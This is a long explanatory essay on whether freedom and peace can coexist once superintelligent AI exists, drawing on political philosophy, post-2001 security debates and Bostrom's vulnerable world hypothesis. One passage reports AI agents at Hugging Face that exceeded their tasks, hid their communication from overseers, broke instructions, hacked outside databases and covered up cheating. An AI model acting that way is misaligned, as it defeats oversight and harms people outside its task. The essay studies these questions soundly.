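# Freedom and Peace in a Society with Superintelligent AI

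## What freedom and peace mean in a society with superintelligent AI

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually every field. Philosophers, AI researchers and policy writers disagree about whether a society that has it can keep both its freedom and its peace. If anyone can direct such a system, someone may use it to kill millions of people, for instance by having it design a disease. If one authority gains the power to stop every such person, that power may also let it rule everyone else. Dean Ball (2026) rejects both outcomes in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, the opening essay of an OpenAI blog on AI and free society. The essay also appeared in Ball's newsletter as *These Parchment Barriers*. Ball writes that the balance of power is wrong both in a world where any malicious individual can easily harm millions and in one where individuals lack broad access to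 AI and control over it.

AI in December 2026 fell short of superintelligence but had advanced quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote that in four years models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, with similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted him on what might come next, a "country of geniuses" that appears around 2027, with some 50 million inhabitants, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner.

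Some popular accounts of superintelligence build a prediction into the definition. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* describes it as a system that keeps improving itself until people are dust in its wake. Great ability does not determine what a system pursues, who directs it or how many such systems exist, and the dispute over freedom and peace is largely about those three things.

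### Three meanings of freedom

*Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin, 1958) separates the question "How far does government interfere with me?" from the question "Who governs me?", which people tend to confuse. Negative liberty, or non-interference, concerns the first question. People have it to the degree that nobody stops them from doing what they could otherwise do. A dictator could grant plenty of it, as the liberal-minded despot Berlin imagines does.

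Positive liberty, in Berlin's terms, is the wish to be one's own master. It includes a share in political control and mastery over one's own impulses. Berlin distrusted talk of inner mastery because rulers have used it to tell people that their "real" selves want what their actual selves resist. The political part is self-government, which means a people has a real share in making and changing the rules it lives under.

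Benjamin Constant drew a similar distinction in his early nineteenth-century lecture *The Liberty of Ancients Compared with that of Moderns*. Citizens of the ancient republics voted on laws, judged magistrates and decided on war in the public square, but they had almost no private independence. In Sparta, a musician could not add a string to his lyre without offending the magistrates. Constant thought modern people mostly want to be left alone, partly because one person has hardly any noticeable influence in a large state. He warned that people absorbed in private life may too easily surrender their share of power to rulers who promise to take care of their happiness, and that without political liberty nothing guarantees private liberty. He wanted institutions that combine the two.

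Defining freedom as non-interference misses one kind of unfreedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the usual example of a slave whose master happens to leave him alone but could start whipping him tomorrow. The slave lacks non-domination, an idea that the philosopher Philip Pettit did most to develop. People have non-domination when nobody holds unchecked power to interfere in their lives, whether or not anyone uses that power.

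A hypothetical case shows how these ideas differ. A student asks an AI assistant how to make a virus spread more easily between people. The assistant could explain, but a law requires it to refuse.

The student loses some freedom from interference, even if they could never have worked out the answer alone. Berlin's remarks on poverty suggest why. On his account, a person too poor to buy bread lacks freedom as well as bread if other people's arrangements cause the poverty, and here lawmakers put the obstacle in place. An assistant too weak to answer would have left the student ignorant but no less free. The loss may well be justified, because the liberty of some depends on restraining others. As Berlin quotes, "Freedom for the pike is death for the minnows". Huw Price and Karina Vold, in the University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence*, point out that losing the freedom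 to keep slaves or put children to work in factories was progress. But Berlin would not let the government claim that the student, deep down, wanted the refusal and therefore gave up nothing.

Whether the law also dominates the student depends on who can change the list of banned subjects, and how. Theorists of non-domination have proposed two tests. Power is acceptable under the first if publicly known rules reliably control it, and under the second if the people subject to it control it themselves. Pettit illustrates the second with a woman who gives a friend the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return them on less than a day's notice, however much she pleads. The friend can frustrate her wishes, but only on terms she set. A student who had set up the assistant to refuse such requests would be in her position, but a student facing a ministry that can add subjects in secret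 would not be, even if the ministry never added one.

Self-government depends on whether the student and their fellow citizens had a real share in making the law and could repeal it. Someone who voted against the ban and lost still had that share.

| Who bans what | Non-interference | Non-domination | Self-government |
|---|---|---|---|
| An elected legislature bans help with weapons of mass killing, and courts can strike the ban down | Slight loss | Kept | Kept |
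| The same legislature, by the same procedure, bans help on hundreds of harmless subjects | Heavy loss | Kept | Kept |
| A majority bans help with such weapons and could extend the ban to a minority's religious texts, with no court to stop it | Slight loss | Lost for the minority | Kept |
| A ministry that answers to no voter bans help with such weapons and can add any subject in secret | Slight loss | Lost | Lost |
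| A despot bans nothing | Kept | Lost | Lost |

So we learn little from a claim that a safety measure reduces freedom unless we know which freedom it reduces. The ban on weapons is worded the same way in three of these rows, but the political situations are very different.

Every ban in the table leads to an open refusal, which at least tells the student that a rule exists. Price and Vold worry that machines could limit people's options so skilfully that nobody notices. Daniel Trusilo (2026), in *AI at the nexus of security and freedom*, already sees a mild version of this in personalised feeds, which nobody has to follow but which determine what each person sees. Trusilo concludes that free choice needs real alternatives, reliable information and time to think. An assistant that quietly gave the student a worse answer would interfere more insidiously than one that refused, because people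 cannot contest a rule they don't know exists.

The other complication is that Berlin's definition counts only obstacles that other human beings create. Taken literally, it implies that a fence a superintelligence put up on its own initiative would be a nuisance, like bad weather, but not a loss of liberty. That seems wrong, because such a system can plan and can single people out. Non-interference makes better sense in this setting if it covers deliberate obstruction by any agent, human or artificial.

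### Peace and security

Peace in the narrow sense is the absence of violence. In *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research*, Johan Galtung (1969) argued that this ideal is too weak if violence means only open fighting, because a society without fighting can still be highly unacceptable. He widened the definition of violence to include anything that keeps people's lives worse than existing knowledge and resources would allow. Under this definition, a death from tuberculosis in 1969 was violence even if no one intended it, because medicine was available, whereas a death from it in the eighteenth century might have been unavoidable and so would not count.

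Galtung's main distinction is between violence that a particular person commits and violence that may have no single person to blame. He called the first personal, as when one husband beats his wife, and the second structural, as when a million husbands keep a million wives in ignorance. Structural violence shows up as unequal power and life chances. He called the absence of personal violence "negative peace" and the absence of structural violence "positive peace". He equated positive peace with social justice, by which he meant an egalitarian distribution of power and resources.

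Superintelligence would greatly expand what counts as violence under positive peace, because the more misery a society is able to prevent, the more of its remaining misery counts as violence. If a system could cure most diseases and its owners kept the cures to themselves, they would breach positive peace without using force. This wider notion also raises a logical difficulty. If peace already includes equal power, a despotism is by definition not peaceful, and the question of whether people must give up freedom to get peace barely arises.

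The narrow sense therefore suits the question better, as long as it includes reliability. Galtung wrote of "latent" violence, a situation so unstable that a small challenge would set off killing. A year without a catastrophic attack is hardly peace if thousands of people could have launched one and happened not to. Peace here means the reliable absence of war, mass violence and catastrophic attack. Galtung also warned that attention to personal violence alone leads very easily to accepting "law and order" societies. That warning still has force, so anyone who uses the narrow sense still has to assess freedom and justice, separately from peace.

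Security, as distinct from peace and freedom, means protection from harm by anyone, including one's own government. When Constant listed what an Englishman, a Frenchman or an American meant by liberty, he began with a form of security: that nobody could be arrested, detained, killed or maltreated at the arbitrary will of others. A police state can have no war and little crime while its citizens live in fear of arbitrary arrest. It has peace, at least as long as the state refrains from mass killing, but its people are not secure. The familiar phrase about trading liberty for security is therefore misleading, because citizens who give their government unchecked power to prevent attacks may gain peace but lose both freedom and security.

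### Where peace can fail

Peace can break down between individuals, between a state and its citizens, between states, and between humans and AI systems. Superintelligence affects each of these relationships differently.

The fear for peace between individuals is that the ability to do harm will spread faster than restraint. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) lists misuse by small actors among the main dangers of powerful AI, chiefly through biological and cyber weapons that many more people could obtain.

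On relations between a state and its citizens, the same essay warns that large actors could misuse AI, even to run a global totalitarianism. AI might change these relations so much, Ball explains, because rulers have always needed soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers, who could withhold their cooperation. If machines can fight and administer, and data centres supply the revenue, a government no longer has to bargain with its people. A 2026 dispute over military contracts was a small early example of the conflicts AI may cause over power, with each side objecting, in effect, to the other's unchecked power. According to the libertarian magazine Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us or Kill Innocent People* (2026), Anthropic refused to sign unless the US Department of Defense promised not to use its technology for autonomous killing machines or domestic mass surveillance. The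 department labelled the company a supply-chain threat, and Anthropic sued. The Pentagon's objection was partly about dependence, as defence undersecretary Emil Michael complained of relying on a single provider that wanted to insert its own policy preferences.

The difficulty between states is that one side's restraint can look like an opportunity to the other. Trusilo wants human judgement to remain part of war, but still holds that no military can responsibly go without capabilities its adversaries will use. Reason opposes Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed moratorium on new AI data centres on similar grounds.

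The relation between humans and AI systems is new, and people disagree about whether "peace" is the right word for it. One test case is an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents went beyond their assigned tasks. The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a sceptical essay, says that the agents communicated covertly through message boards, violated instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up cheating. It finds little evidence that they acted of their own volition. Ball takes the incident as a sign that not every risk starts with a malicious human. Volition matters less for keeping the peace than it may seem, since the sceptics themselves accept that software need not be autonomous to do terrible damage.

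### The two positions

The argument that the trade-off between freedom and peace is unavoidable assumes that superintelligence makes mass murder easy for whoever directs it. Among billions of people, a few will want to commit it, and keeping the peace means stopping every attempt. Only an authority that sees nearly everything, and that nobody can resist, could do so. People under such an authority keep only the freedom it chooses to leave them. They may still have a great deal of non-interference, but they no longer have non-domination, and they govern themselves only for as long as the authority permits.

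On this view, handing the task to a machine does not help. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that if malicious people cannot control an AI, everyone else has also lost the freedom to use it as they see fit, but if malicious people can control it, it is unsafe. He writes that "every option subjects us either to loss of safety or to loss of control." The philosopher Robert Sparrow concludes in the journal *AI & Society* that, to the extent that superintelligence is a real prospect, concern for human freedom is a strong reason to halt the research that might produce it.

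People who think freedom and peace can coexist reject the choice between unlimited power for everyone and total power for one authority. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, the technologist Ramez Naam contrasts a world that depends entirely on one supremely powerful AI, built first by trustworthy people, with a world where almost everyone has AI and the systems check one another. He expects accidents and malicious use in the second world but prefers it because more than a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. In the interview *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) adds that broad access lets defenders secure their own systems, and that competing developers could have their AIs test one another.

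Ball would decentralise less. He takes his model from the American Founders, who tried to make powers check each other rather than spread power as widely as possible. He accepts that a small but serious category of risks needs collective action, which should be as narrow and modest as possible. When an AI takes a high-stakes action that affects bystanders, people should be able to trace it to a responsible person or organisation, through mechanisms that protect privacy and allow anonymous use. People would give up a little non-interference where the risks are most serious, but keep their non-domination and self-government. Ball acknowledges that protecting individual autonomy can reduce security or growth, and he would protect it anyway.

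Much of the disagreement stems from different estimates of how much damage one attacker or runaway system could do before anyone responded. Naam says he would reconsider his preference if he believed a single AI model could by itself pose a material risk of human extinction.

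## What it means to trade freedom against peace

The claim that people must trade freedom against peace can mean three things. The two values might exclude each other by definition, and clearer definitions would settle that conflict. They might conflict because of the tools and institutions a society has, and better tools can end that conflict. Or they might conflict only after the society has made every improvement that increases one without reducing the other, when it has to choose between more freedom and more peace.

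If freedom means that nobody ever stops anyone from doing anything, it conflicts with peace by definition. A police officer who prevents a murder then reduces freedom, and no invention could change that. But a murder takes away everything the victim could have done, so preventing it can still leave people with more freedom in total. Beaumont (2019), in *Mill and Pettit on Freedom, Domination, and Freedom-as-Domination*, quotes an 1870 speech in which the philosopher John Stuart Mill joked that someone might call him no lover of liberty for not letting kings guillotine people at their pleasure. Mill said the liberty he stood up for was the equal liberty of all.

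Definitions can also hide a real conflict. People want to enjoy their liberties securely, for instance without fear of arbitrary arrest. In *Safety and Security* (2012), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that it is too hasty to conclude from this that liberty and security cannot conflict. Someone worried about attacks can restate the trade as one between the assurance of liberty and the assurance of physical safety, and Waldron advises against using wordplay to stop them.

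A conflict of means depends on what people can do at the time. Suppose the police can find a bomb in the post only by opening every parcel. Citizens must then choose between privacy and protection from parcel bombs. A scanner that detected explosives and recorded nothing else would end the conflict without changing what anyone meant by freedom or peace. A new explosive that the scanner could not detect would bring the conflict back.

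### The trade-off frontier

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule gave the best-known account of the remaining kind of conflict in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). *The Social Cost Frontier* (Blackman 2011) describes their graph, which has liberty on one axis and security on the other. By security they meant the state's ability to protect people, chiefly from terrorism, so the term is close to peace in the narrow sense. A curve marks the trade-off frontier, the set of arrangements in which a society cannot get more of one value without losing some of the other.

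Let F(a) and P(a) be the freedom and peace that people have under arrangement a. Arrangement a lies on the frontier if no available arrangement b scores at least as high on both and higher on at least one. Three arrangements with invented scores out of ten show how this works.

| Arrangement | Freedom | Peace | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policing | 6 | 3 | No |
| Policing under law | 8 | 7 | Yes |
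| Total surveillance | 3 | 8 | Yes |

Moving from no policing to policing under law increases both freedom and peace, so it doesn't sacrifice one for the other. Without police, people lose much of their freedom to robbers, extortionists and armed gangs. They get most of it back when officers who obey the law restrain these criminals.

Moving from policing under law to total surveillance trades five points of freedom for one point of peace. If someone values each point of peace w times as much as a point of freedom, policing under law is worth 8 + 7w to them and total surveillance 3 + 8w. They should prefer surveillance only if w is greater than 5. The graph doesn't show what w should be. In the passages Blackman quotes, Posner and Vermeule likewise say that the best point on the frontier depends entirely on the values of the people in the society.

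Here, freedom and peace coexist if some available arrangement gives people at least a stated minimum of each. People who agree on how each arrangement scores on freedom and peace can still disagree about whether the two coexist, because they may set different minimums.

| Minimum freedom | Minimum peace | Arrangements that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | All three |
| 5 | 5 | Policing under law |
| 3 | 8 | Total surveillance |
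| 5 | 8 | None |

Two people can therefore agree about what every institution would do and still disagree about whether freedom and peace can coexist. Someone who thinks a single attack could kill millions may insist on 8 for peace, while someone who expects attacks to kill dozens may accept 7.

The scores can also change. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that future inventions could reduce the peace that lawful policing achieves. Suppose a new weapon cuts that score from 7 to 4. If both minimums are 5, coexistence then fails until someone devises a better arrangement. Using a single score for freedom is also a simplification. The despot who bans nothing would score well if the test measured only non-interference, so a careful test would set a minimum for each kind of freedom.

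### Hobbes, Locke and Mill

Thomas Hobbes, who lived through the English Civil War, gave the classic argument that freedom is worth little without someone to keep the peace. Without a common power, everyone is free to do whatever they judge useful, including to one another. In *On the Citizen* (1642), Hobbes called this liberty fruitless, because a person who may do anything to others must also suffer anything from them. Nobody will plant a field if a neighbour can take the harvest. Reasonable people therefore give up their natural liberty to a sovereign strong enough to deter violence. In a passage Waldron quotes, Hobbes counts people as secure when they foresee no violence that the sovereign's power could not deter. Hobbes also thought the sovereign owed his subjects as happy a life as possible, not just survival.

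This is a good explanation of why policing under law can give people both more freedom and more peace than no policing. But Hobbes went further and wanted a sovereign whom no court or parliament could overrule. He thought divided authority would end in civil war, which he considered worse than anything a ruler was likely to do to the population. The same reasoning seems to imply that there should be a sovereign over all states, which Immanuel Kant feared would turn into despotism.

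John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people who submit to an absolute ruler need protection from him. When he wrongs them, they have no judge to appeal to, so in relation to him they are still in the lawless condition they wanted to escape. Locke compared them to people who take care to avoid polecats and foxes but think it safe to be devoured by lions. He also thought it much worse to face the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 others than that of 100,000 separate men. He wanted settled laws, a legislature that people had consented to, and a right to resist rulers who broke their trust. Even so, he left the executive a "prerogative" to act for the public good without legal authority.

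Locke's objection concerns peace as well as freedom. The peace score of 8 for total surveillance is right only if the people who watch never use what they learn to kill their opponents. If they might, the score could fall to 5, and policing under law would then be better for both peace and freedom, leaving no trade to make. Hobbes and Locke thus disagree largely about a matter of fact, whether people have more to fear from civil war or from a ruler nobody can resist. Superintelligence could make Locke's fear more serious, because his commander needed 100,000 people to obey him, and a ruler with the machines Ball describes would not need them.

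Mill accepted parts of both arguments. In *On Liberty* (1859) he likened the king to a bird of prey that people keep to protect them from lesser vultures, but that may be just as eager to feed on the flock. Beaumont quotes Mill's account that liberty, to people living under such kings, meant a limit on the ruler's power. They first demanded rights that rulers must not breach, and later added constitutional checks that required the community's consent for important acts of government. Still, in an 1825 speech Mill called the sacrifice of independence an evil, to be accepted only for the sake of a greater good. Wittes (2016), in *Against A Crude Balance*, calls the relation between liberty and security a "hostile symbiosis", in which each depends on the other and also threatens it.

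### The dispute after 2001

Posner and Vermeule used the frontier to defend a strong government response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They argued that people value security more after such an attack, so a rational government will give up some liberty for a larger gain in security. They wanted governments to have wide latitude in emergencies, and they wanted judges not to second-guess security policy. Vermeule still defended American policy in *Trading liberty for security* (2016), where he wrote that it had traded some liberty for greater gains in security, though it was not optimal in every detail. He added that fear can be useful when it makes a government adapt to new evidence.

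Posner and Vermeule's defence requires that governments already be on or near the frontier. A government below the frontier could make people safer without reducing their liberty. *The Unbalanced Imagery of Anti-Terrorism Policy* (Macdonald, 2009) sets out their reasons for thinking that advanced democracies rarely miss such chances. They argued that civil libertarians and security hawks would unite against a policy that needlessly harmed both liberty and security, and they saw few such alliances.

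Macdonald thinks governments miss plenty of chances to increase security or liberty without reducing the other. As many as nine million shipping containers entered the United States in 2004, and 95 per cent of containers went uninspected, although searching cargo doesn't restrict anyone's civil liberties. He also cites a British law of 2001 that allowed ministers to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against it in 2004, reasoning that if the government could manage without detaining British suspects, it did not need to detain foreign ones. Macdonald infers that ministers could have freed the foreigners without reducing security. This example is weaker than the containers, because detaining some dangerous people may make the public safer than detaining none, even if the government chooses unfairly whom to detain.

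Searching containers costs money, and Posner and Vermeule argue that because government budgets are limited, extra spending on security means giving up something else. Macdonald agrees. The FBI, for example, moved 67 per cent of the agents who had worked on criminal investigations to counterterrorism, and some police chiefs partly blamed the diversion of resources for a rise in violent crime in 2005. But Macdonald points out that security budgets tend to grow along with the fear of attack. The graph would need a third axis for everything else a society could buy, since people may prefer to pay higher taxes for their safety rather than give up freedom.

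More intrusion can make people less safe. The FBI uses national security letters to demand records, and its requests rose from about 8,500 in 2000 to 56,000 in 2004. In December 2003, after a tip about a possible attack on New Year's Eve, it used them to try to get guest lists from Las Vegas casinos. Macdonald asks whether a stricter legal threshold would have made the country safer by keeping agents focused on better leads. If so, a rule that both sides saw as a concession to liberty would have improved security too. Macdonald also points out that Posner and Vermeule themselves believe civil libertarians sometimes panic and oppose measures that would help both liberty and security. In that case, he argues, the lack of an alliance in favour of a measure is poor evidence that it would harm either value.

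Macdonald is harsher on another popular image, a pair of scales, which the American judge Richard Posner had used to describe the same problem. If the liberty pan is heavier than the security pan, a government can make the scales more level by taking liberty away, even if nobody becomes safer. The frontier graph shows such a change as purely a loss.

Waldron's objections concern what the axes measure. Liberty is not one quantity. Taking off one's shoes at an airport and sitting in prison without trial both reduce liberty, but few people would say that enough shoe removals add up to a detention. In The New York Review of Books in 2007, Waldron called the logic of the trade-off treacherous because people who accept it in easy cases like the shoe removal then hear it used to justify warrantless spying, mass detention and abusive interrogation. These take away rights, which are supposed to limit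 how much a society can demand of anyone for the general good.

He also asks who loses freedom and who gains safety. Someone who wears a seat belt gives up a little liberty and becomes safer in return. When an airline removes Muslim men from a flight because another passenger saw them praying, the men lose liberty and the other passengers gain any safety that results. Averages can hide such losses. Suppose each person in a society of 100 has a freedom score of 8. If the government detains five members of a minority and their scores drop to 1, average freedom falls only to 7.65. The society would still meet a minimum average of 5, even though five people had fallen below that level. The minimums must therefore apply to each person for coexistence to mean much.

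Safety can be just as unevenly shared, because measures meant to protect the public can endanger some of its members. In July 2005, British police hunting for suicide bombers shot and killed Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent Brazilian electrician, at a London Underground station.

Sometimes people give up liberty and get only the appearance of safety. Waldron's explanation, as summarised in Sagar's *Who Holds the Balance?* (2009), is that citizens want to see their government do something striking after an attack. Waldron's 2007 essay discusses *Less Safe, Less Free* by the law professors David Cole and Jules Lobel. The US Justice Department counted 515 deportations among its successes against terrorism, but Cole and Lobel argue that the people deported must have been cleared of terrorism, since the FBI did not allow suspects to be deported. They also think harsh measures drove angry young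 men towards terrorist groups.

Waldron recognises that the evidence on whether Americans had become safer was poor. The United States had suffered no further successful attack, apart from the anthrax letters of 2001. Supporters of the government's policy could say that it had worked, and sceptics could say that the threat had been small all along. The record was especially awkward for Cole and Lobel, who held that the policy was making attacks more likely.

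Citizens find such claims harder to judge because governments keep much of the evidence secret. Sagar imagines a country, Peacestan, whose government imposes a curfew, saying that a neighbour is about to invade. To decide whether the curfew is worth it, citizens need to know how likely an invasion is and whether a curfew would help prevent it. The government says that publishing this information would expose its sources. Only officials can then form an informed opinion about the curfew, and they also decide which secrets to release. So even if a frontier exists, citizens may have to trust the government about where it lies.

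Mark Neocleous objects to the whole discussion. In *Security, Liberty and the Myth of Balance* (2007), he argues that liberalism's central value has always been security, and that talk of balance disguises this. In his view, liberals therefore cannot effectively resist demands for more security, and critics should question the concept of security itself. His argument does not refute the frontier, but it identifies a weakness in debates about it, since people who argue only over how much liberty to give up for security have already let someone else decide what counts as a threat.

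In *Security and Liberty* (2014), Vermeule replied that some critics had redefined one value as part of the other, and that others had shown only that some policies lie below the frontier. Neither point contradicts the model, and he thought nobody had proposed a clear alternative. He is right that the frontier exists, since in any finite list of arrangements scored on two values, at least one arrangement must lie on it. But because this is true whatever the scores are, the frontier's existence does not support any particular security measure.

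We can also know that a frontier exists without knowing its shape. The blog post *On trading off security and liberty* (2011) objects that the smooth curve in Posner and Vermeule's graph makes trades look gradual, when a slight gain in security might require a drastic loss of liberty. Each new policy may also move the frontier, and a government may be unable to tell whether it is on the frontier. The post concludes that this ignorance is a reason to lean towards keeping existing liberties. That conclusion is doubtful, because someone who fears an irreversible catastrophe can cite the same ignorance as a reason for precaution.

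The model of a frontier between freedom and peace is still useful for working out what a government must show when it wants to restrict freedom for the sake of peace. The government should explain why less restrictive options would not be enough, how much violence the measure would prevent after subtracting any it provokes, and who would lose freedom to make whom safer.

### Security as a condition of every right

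Meisels (2005), in *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty*, concludes that safety and liberty cannot be balanced against each other, because safety is a prerequisite of liberty. The argument is close to Hobbes's and draws on the classical theory of the social contract, in which people form a state for the sake of security. Yet a prerequisite can compete with what it makes possible. People need to eat before they can enjoy books, but someone who has eaten may reasonably buy a book instead of a second dinner.

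The American philosopher Henry Shue gave a more precise version of the argument in *Basic Rights* (1980). In his view, having a right means having a justified demand that society guarantee the actual enjoyment of something. People cannot fully enjoy a right to assemble, for example, if others can credibly threaten to beat or murder them when they attend a meeting. The same is true of every other right, so anyone who has any rights must have a right to physical security. Shue called a right "basic" when people cannot enjoy other rights without it.

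Shue's argument can seem to support mass surveillance, though he did not write to defend it. Waldron (2009), in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, considers people who would bravely accept more danger to keep their rights. If rights are worth nothing without security, such bravery makes no sense. Sagar reports Richard Tuck's fear that the language of rights itself lets a state override civil liberties in the name of protecting life, once people rank the right to life above other rights. Tuck would rather justify civil liberties by their usefulness, which allows citizens to risk some safety for a way of life they value.

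Shue's argument does not by itself justify unlimited security. People need enough security to enjoy a right, but that may be much less than the maximum possible. In the invented example, people under lawful policing can already hold a meeting without much fear of attack. Total surveillance would make them slightly safer on the way there, but might leave them too frightened to speak.

Waldron adds that if people value security only for the sake of their rights, it is perverse to give it absolute priority over them, because they would put everything into securing a condition for those rights and nothing into the rights themselves. A necessary condition may not be worth having if the other conditions are missing. Astronaut training is necessary for a trip to the moon, but pointless for someone who will never get a place on a rocket. Likewise, safety from terrorists does little for free speech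 in a country that jails its critics.

Shue's argument also applies to threats from officials. A secret policeman who beats people for attending a meeting stops them from enjoying their right to assemble just as effectively as a terrorist does. A state that cited Shue to justify unchecked power would therefore be violating the right it claimed to protect. Shue also counted some liberties as basic, including effective participation in the decisions that govern one's life, partly because people without it cannot rely on keeping their other rights.

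A defender of surveillance could argue from survival alone, without appealing to other rights. Waldron grants that many people value their lives for their own sake and fight to keep them even when they cannot have a life of enjoyment and autonomy. If an attack might kill nearly everyone, it would be reasonable to set the minimum for peace very high, perhaps higher than policing under law could achieve. Whether that is so depends on how many people could launch such an attack and how well others could stop them.

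## How widely available destructive power endangers peace

Few people want to kill on a vast scale, and societies have survived those who do because they rarely had the means. The case for giving up a great deal of freedom to keep the peace starts from the possibility that technology will give such people the means.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people can't un-invent things. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided black balls through luck rather than careful technology policy.

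Bostrom uses nuclear weapons as an example of a dangerous technology that, luckily, turned out to be hard to make. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. He imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered that a bomb could instead be made from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

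In this "easy nukes" scenario, Szilard could hardly have kept the secret. His colleagues would not have stopped publishing unless he told them why, which would have spread the knowledge. A government could close the physics departments, but the students it expelled would wonder what the danger was, and some would work it out. It could confiscate glass, but broken pieces would lie around for years. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. In the version he calls optimistic, governments hold society together with informants, police raids, digital monitoring and executions on the spot.

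Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, estimates that electricity with the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000, so the cost of energy is not what keeps bombs scarce. He uses "recipes for ruin" to mean easy-to-follow instructions that could cause a catastrophe and that governments could barely control.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

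According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He means a world like today's, with three features. States cannot watch people closely enough to stop nearly every serious crime in advance. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely, and while many act out of self-interest, a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

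Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people (1.2 billion of the 8 billion now alive) or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures, and people who distrust surveillance might still accept it to prevent the destruction of whole regions.

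The hypothesis covers several kinds of danger, including weapons that give an advantage to the state that strikes first. Individuals become a danger when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people willing to destroy civilisation would probably do it. Ease and destructiveness can substitute for each other. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a germ that killed billions with a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

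He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen also takes it seriously, but points out that nobody can test it in the usual way. The hypothesis covers every technology people might ever invent, and the harm each one does depends on the society around it. Fire, for example, is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines, building codes and fireproof materials.

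The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands whose grains each have a thin inert coating. Fire would be unknown there, and the idea of it would seem absurd to the inhabitants. Once they understood enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, one of them might set the whole landscape alight. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example illustrates how a catastrophe can be easy to cause even if it has never happened naturally. People who understand what they are doing may find dangerous combinations that random natural processes have missed, because they can search where those combinations are likely to be.

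In a 2018 blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson raises a different worry, that extreme scenarios will make bad policy, just as bad cases are said to make bad law. Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks of stronger government because, he explains, people know them well. Hanson replies that anyone who looks for new and extreme benefits of stronger government should also look for new and extreme harms. This is a fair criticism of using the hypothesis alone to choose a policy, which Bostrom says he is not doing, but it doesn't make the danger smaller.

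### Why freedom could become more dangerous

The philosopher Michael Huemer reached a similar conclusion while looking for a strong argument against libertarianism. *The Case for Tyranny* (2020) argues that freedom plus technology equals existential risk, meaning a risk to human survival. Technology tends to become more potent, so its users can produce larger effects, and more efficient, so they need less money, time and skill. People can also turn almost any technology to bad ends. For example, jet aircraft need enormous energy to carry crowds across oceans, and the attackers of 11 September 2001 directed that energy at buildings. If these trends continue far enough, one person will be able to destroy everything cheaply, and Huemer writes that someone among 8 billion people will want to do so.

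He thinks even tiny risks of this kind matter because so many people might live in the future. If humanity lasts another million years at its present size, and people live for 80 years, 100 trillion people are still to come. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction then means an expected loss of 100 million lives. But the same calculation makes a one-in-a-million chance of permanent tyranny look enormous too, so it isn't enough on its own to settle how much power a government should have.

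Huemer also says that freer societies have more crime, and cites the low crime rates of the Soviet bloc. One reader of his post doubted the official statistics. Another, whose parents had travelled there, reported little violence but a huge amount of bribery and theft from the state. Huemer's argument does not depend on this comparison, because it requires only that privacy sometimes helps people prepare an attack and that the damage they could do keeps growing.

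Hanson doubts that the damage small groups can do has been growing. In 2018 he had yet to see data showing such growth over time, whether with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes or computers. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who said in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that weapons had become vastly more lethal up to the hydrogen bomb, but that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles were about equally lethal per dollar. The heavier weapons also needed large support teams.

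These observations are evidence against the claim that the trend is already under way. They are less reassuring about the future, because cost and the need for a team have held individuals back, and software could weaken both limits. A person who copies finished software does not pay to develop it, and if the software can do the work of skilled people, its user may no longer need a team.

### The arithmetic of rare attackers

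Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out mass destruction and that punishment could not deter them. One in a million among 8 billion people is 8,000. If each of them independently has a chance q of succeeding in a given year, the chance of a year without a successful attack is (1 − q)^8000, which is almost exactly exp(−8,000q) for small q.

| Each person's yearly chance of success (q) | Average attacks per year | Chance of a year without one | Chance of a decade without one |
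|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.08 | 92% | 45% |
| 1 in 800,000 | 0.01 | 99% | 90% |
| 1 in 8 million | 0.001 | 99.9% | 99% |

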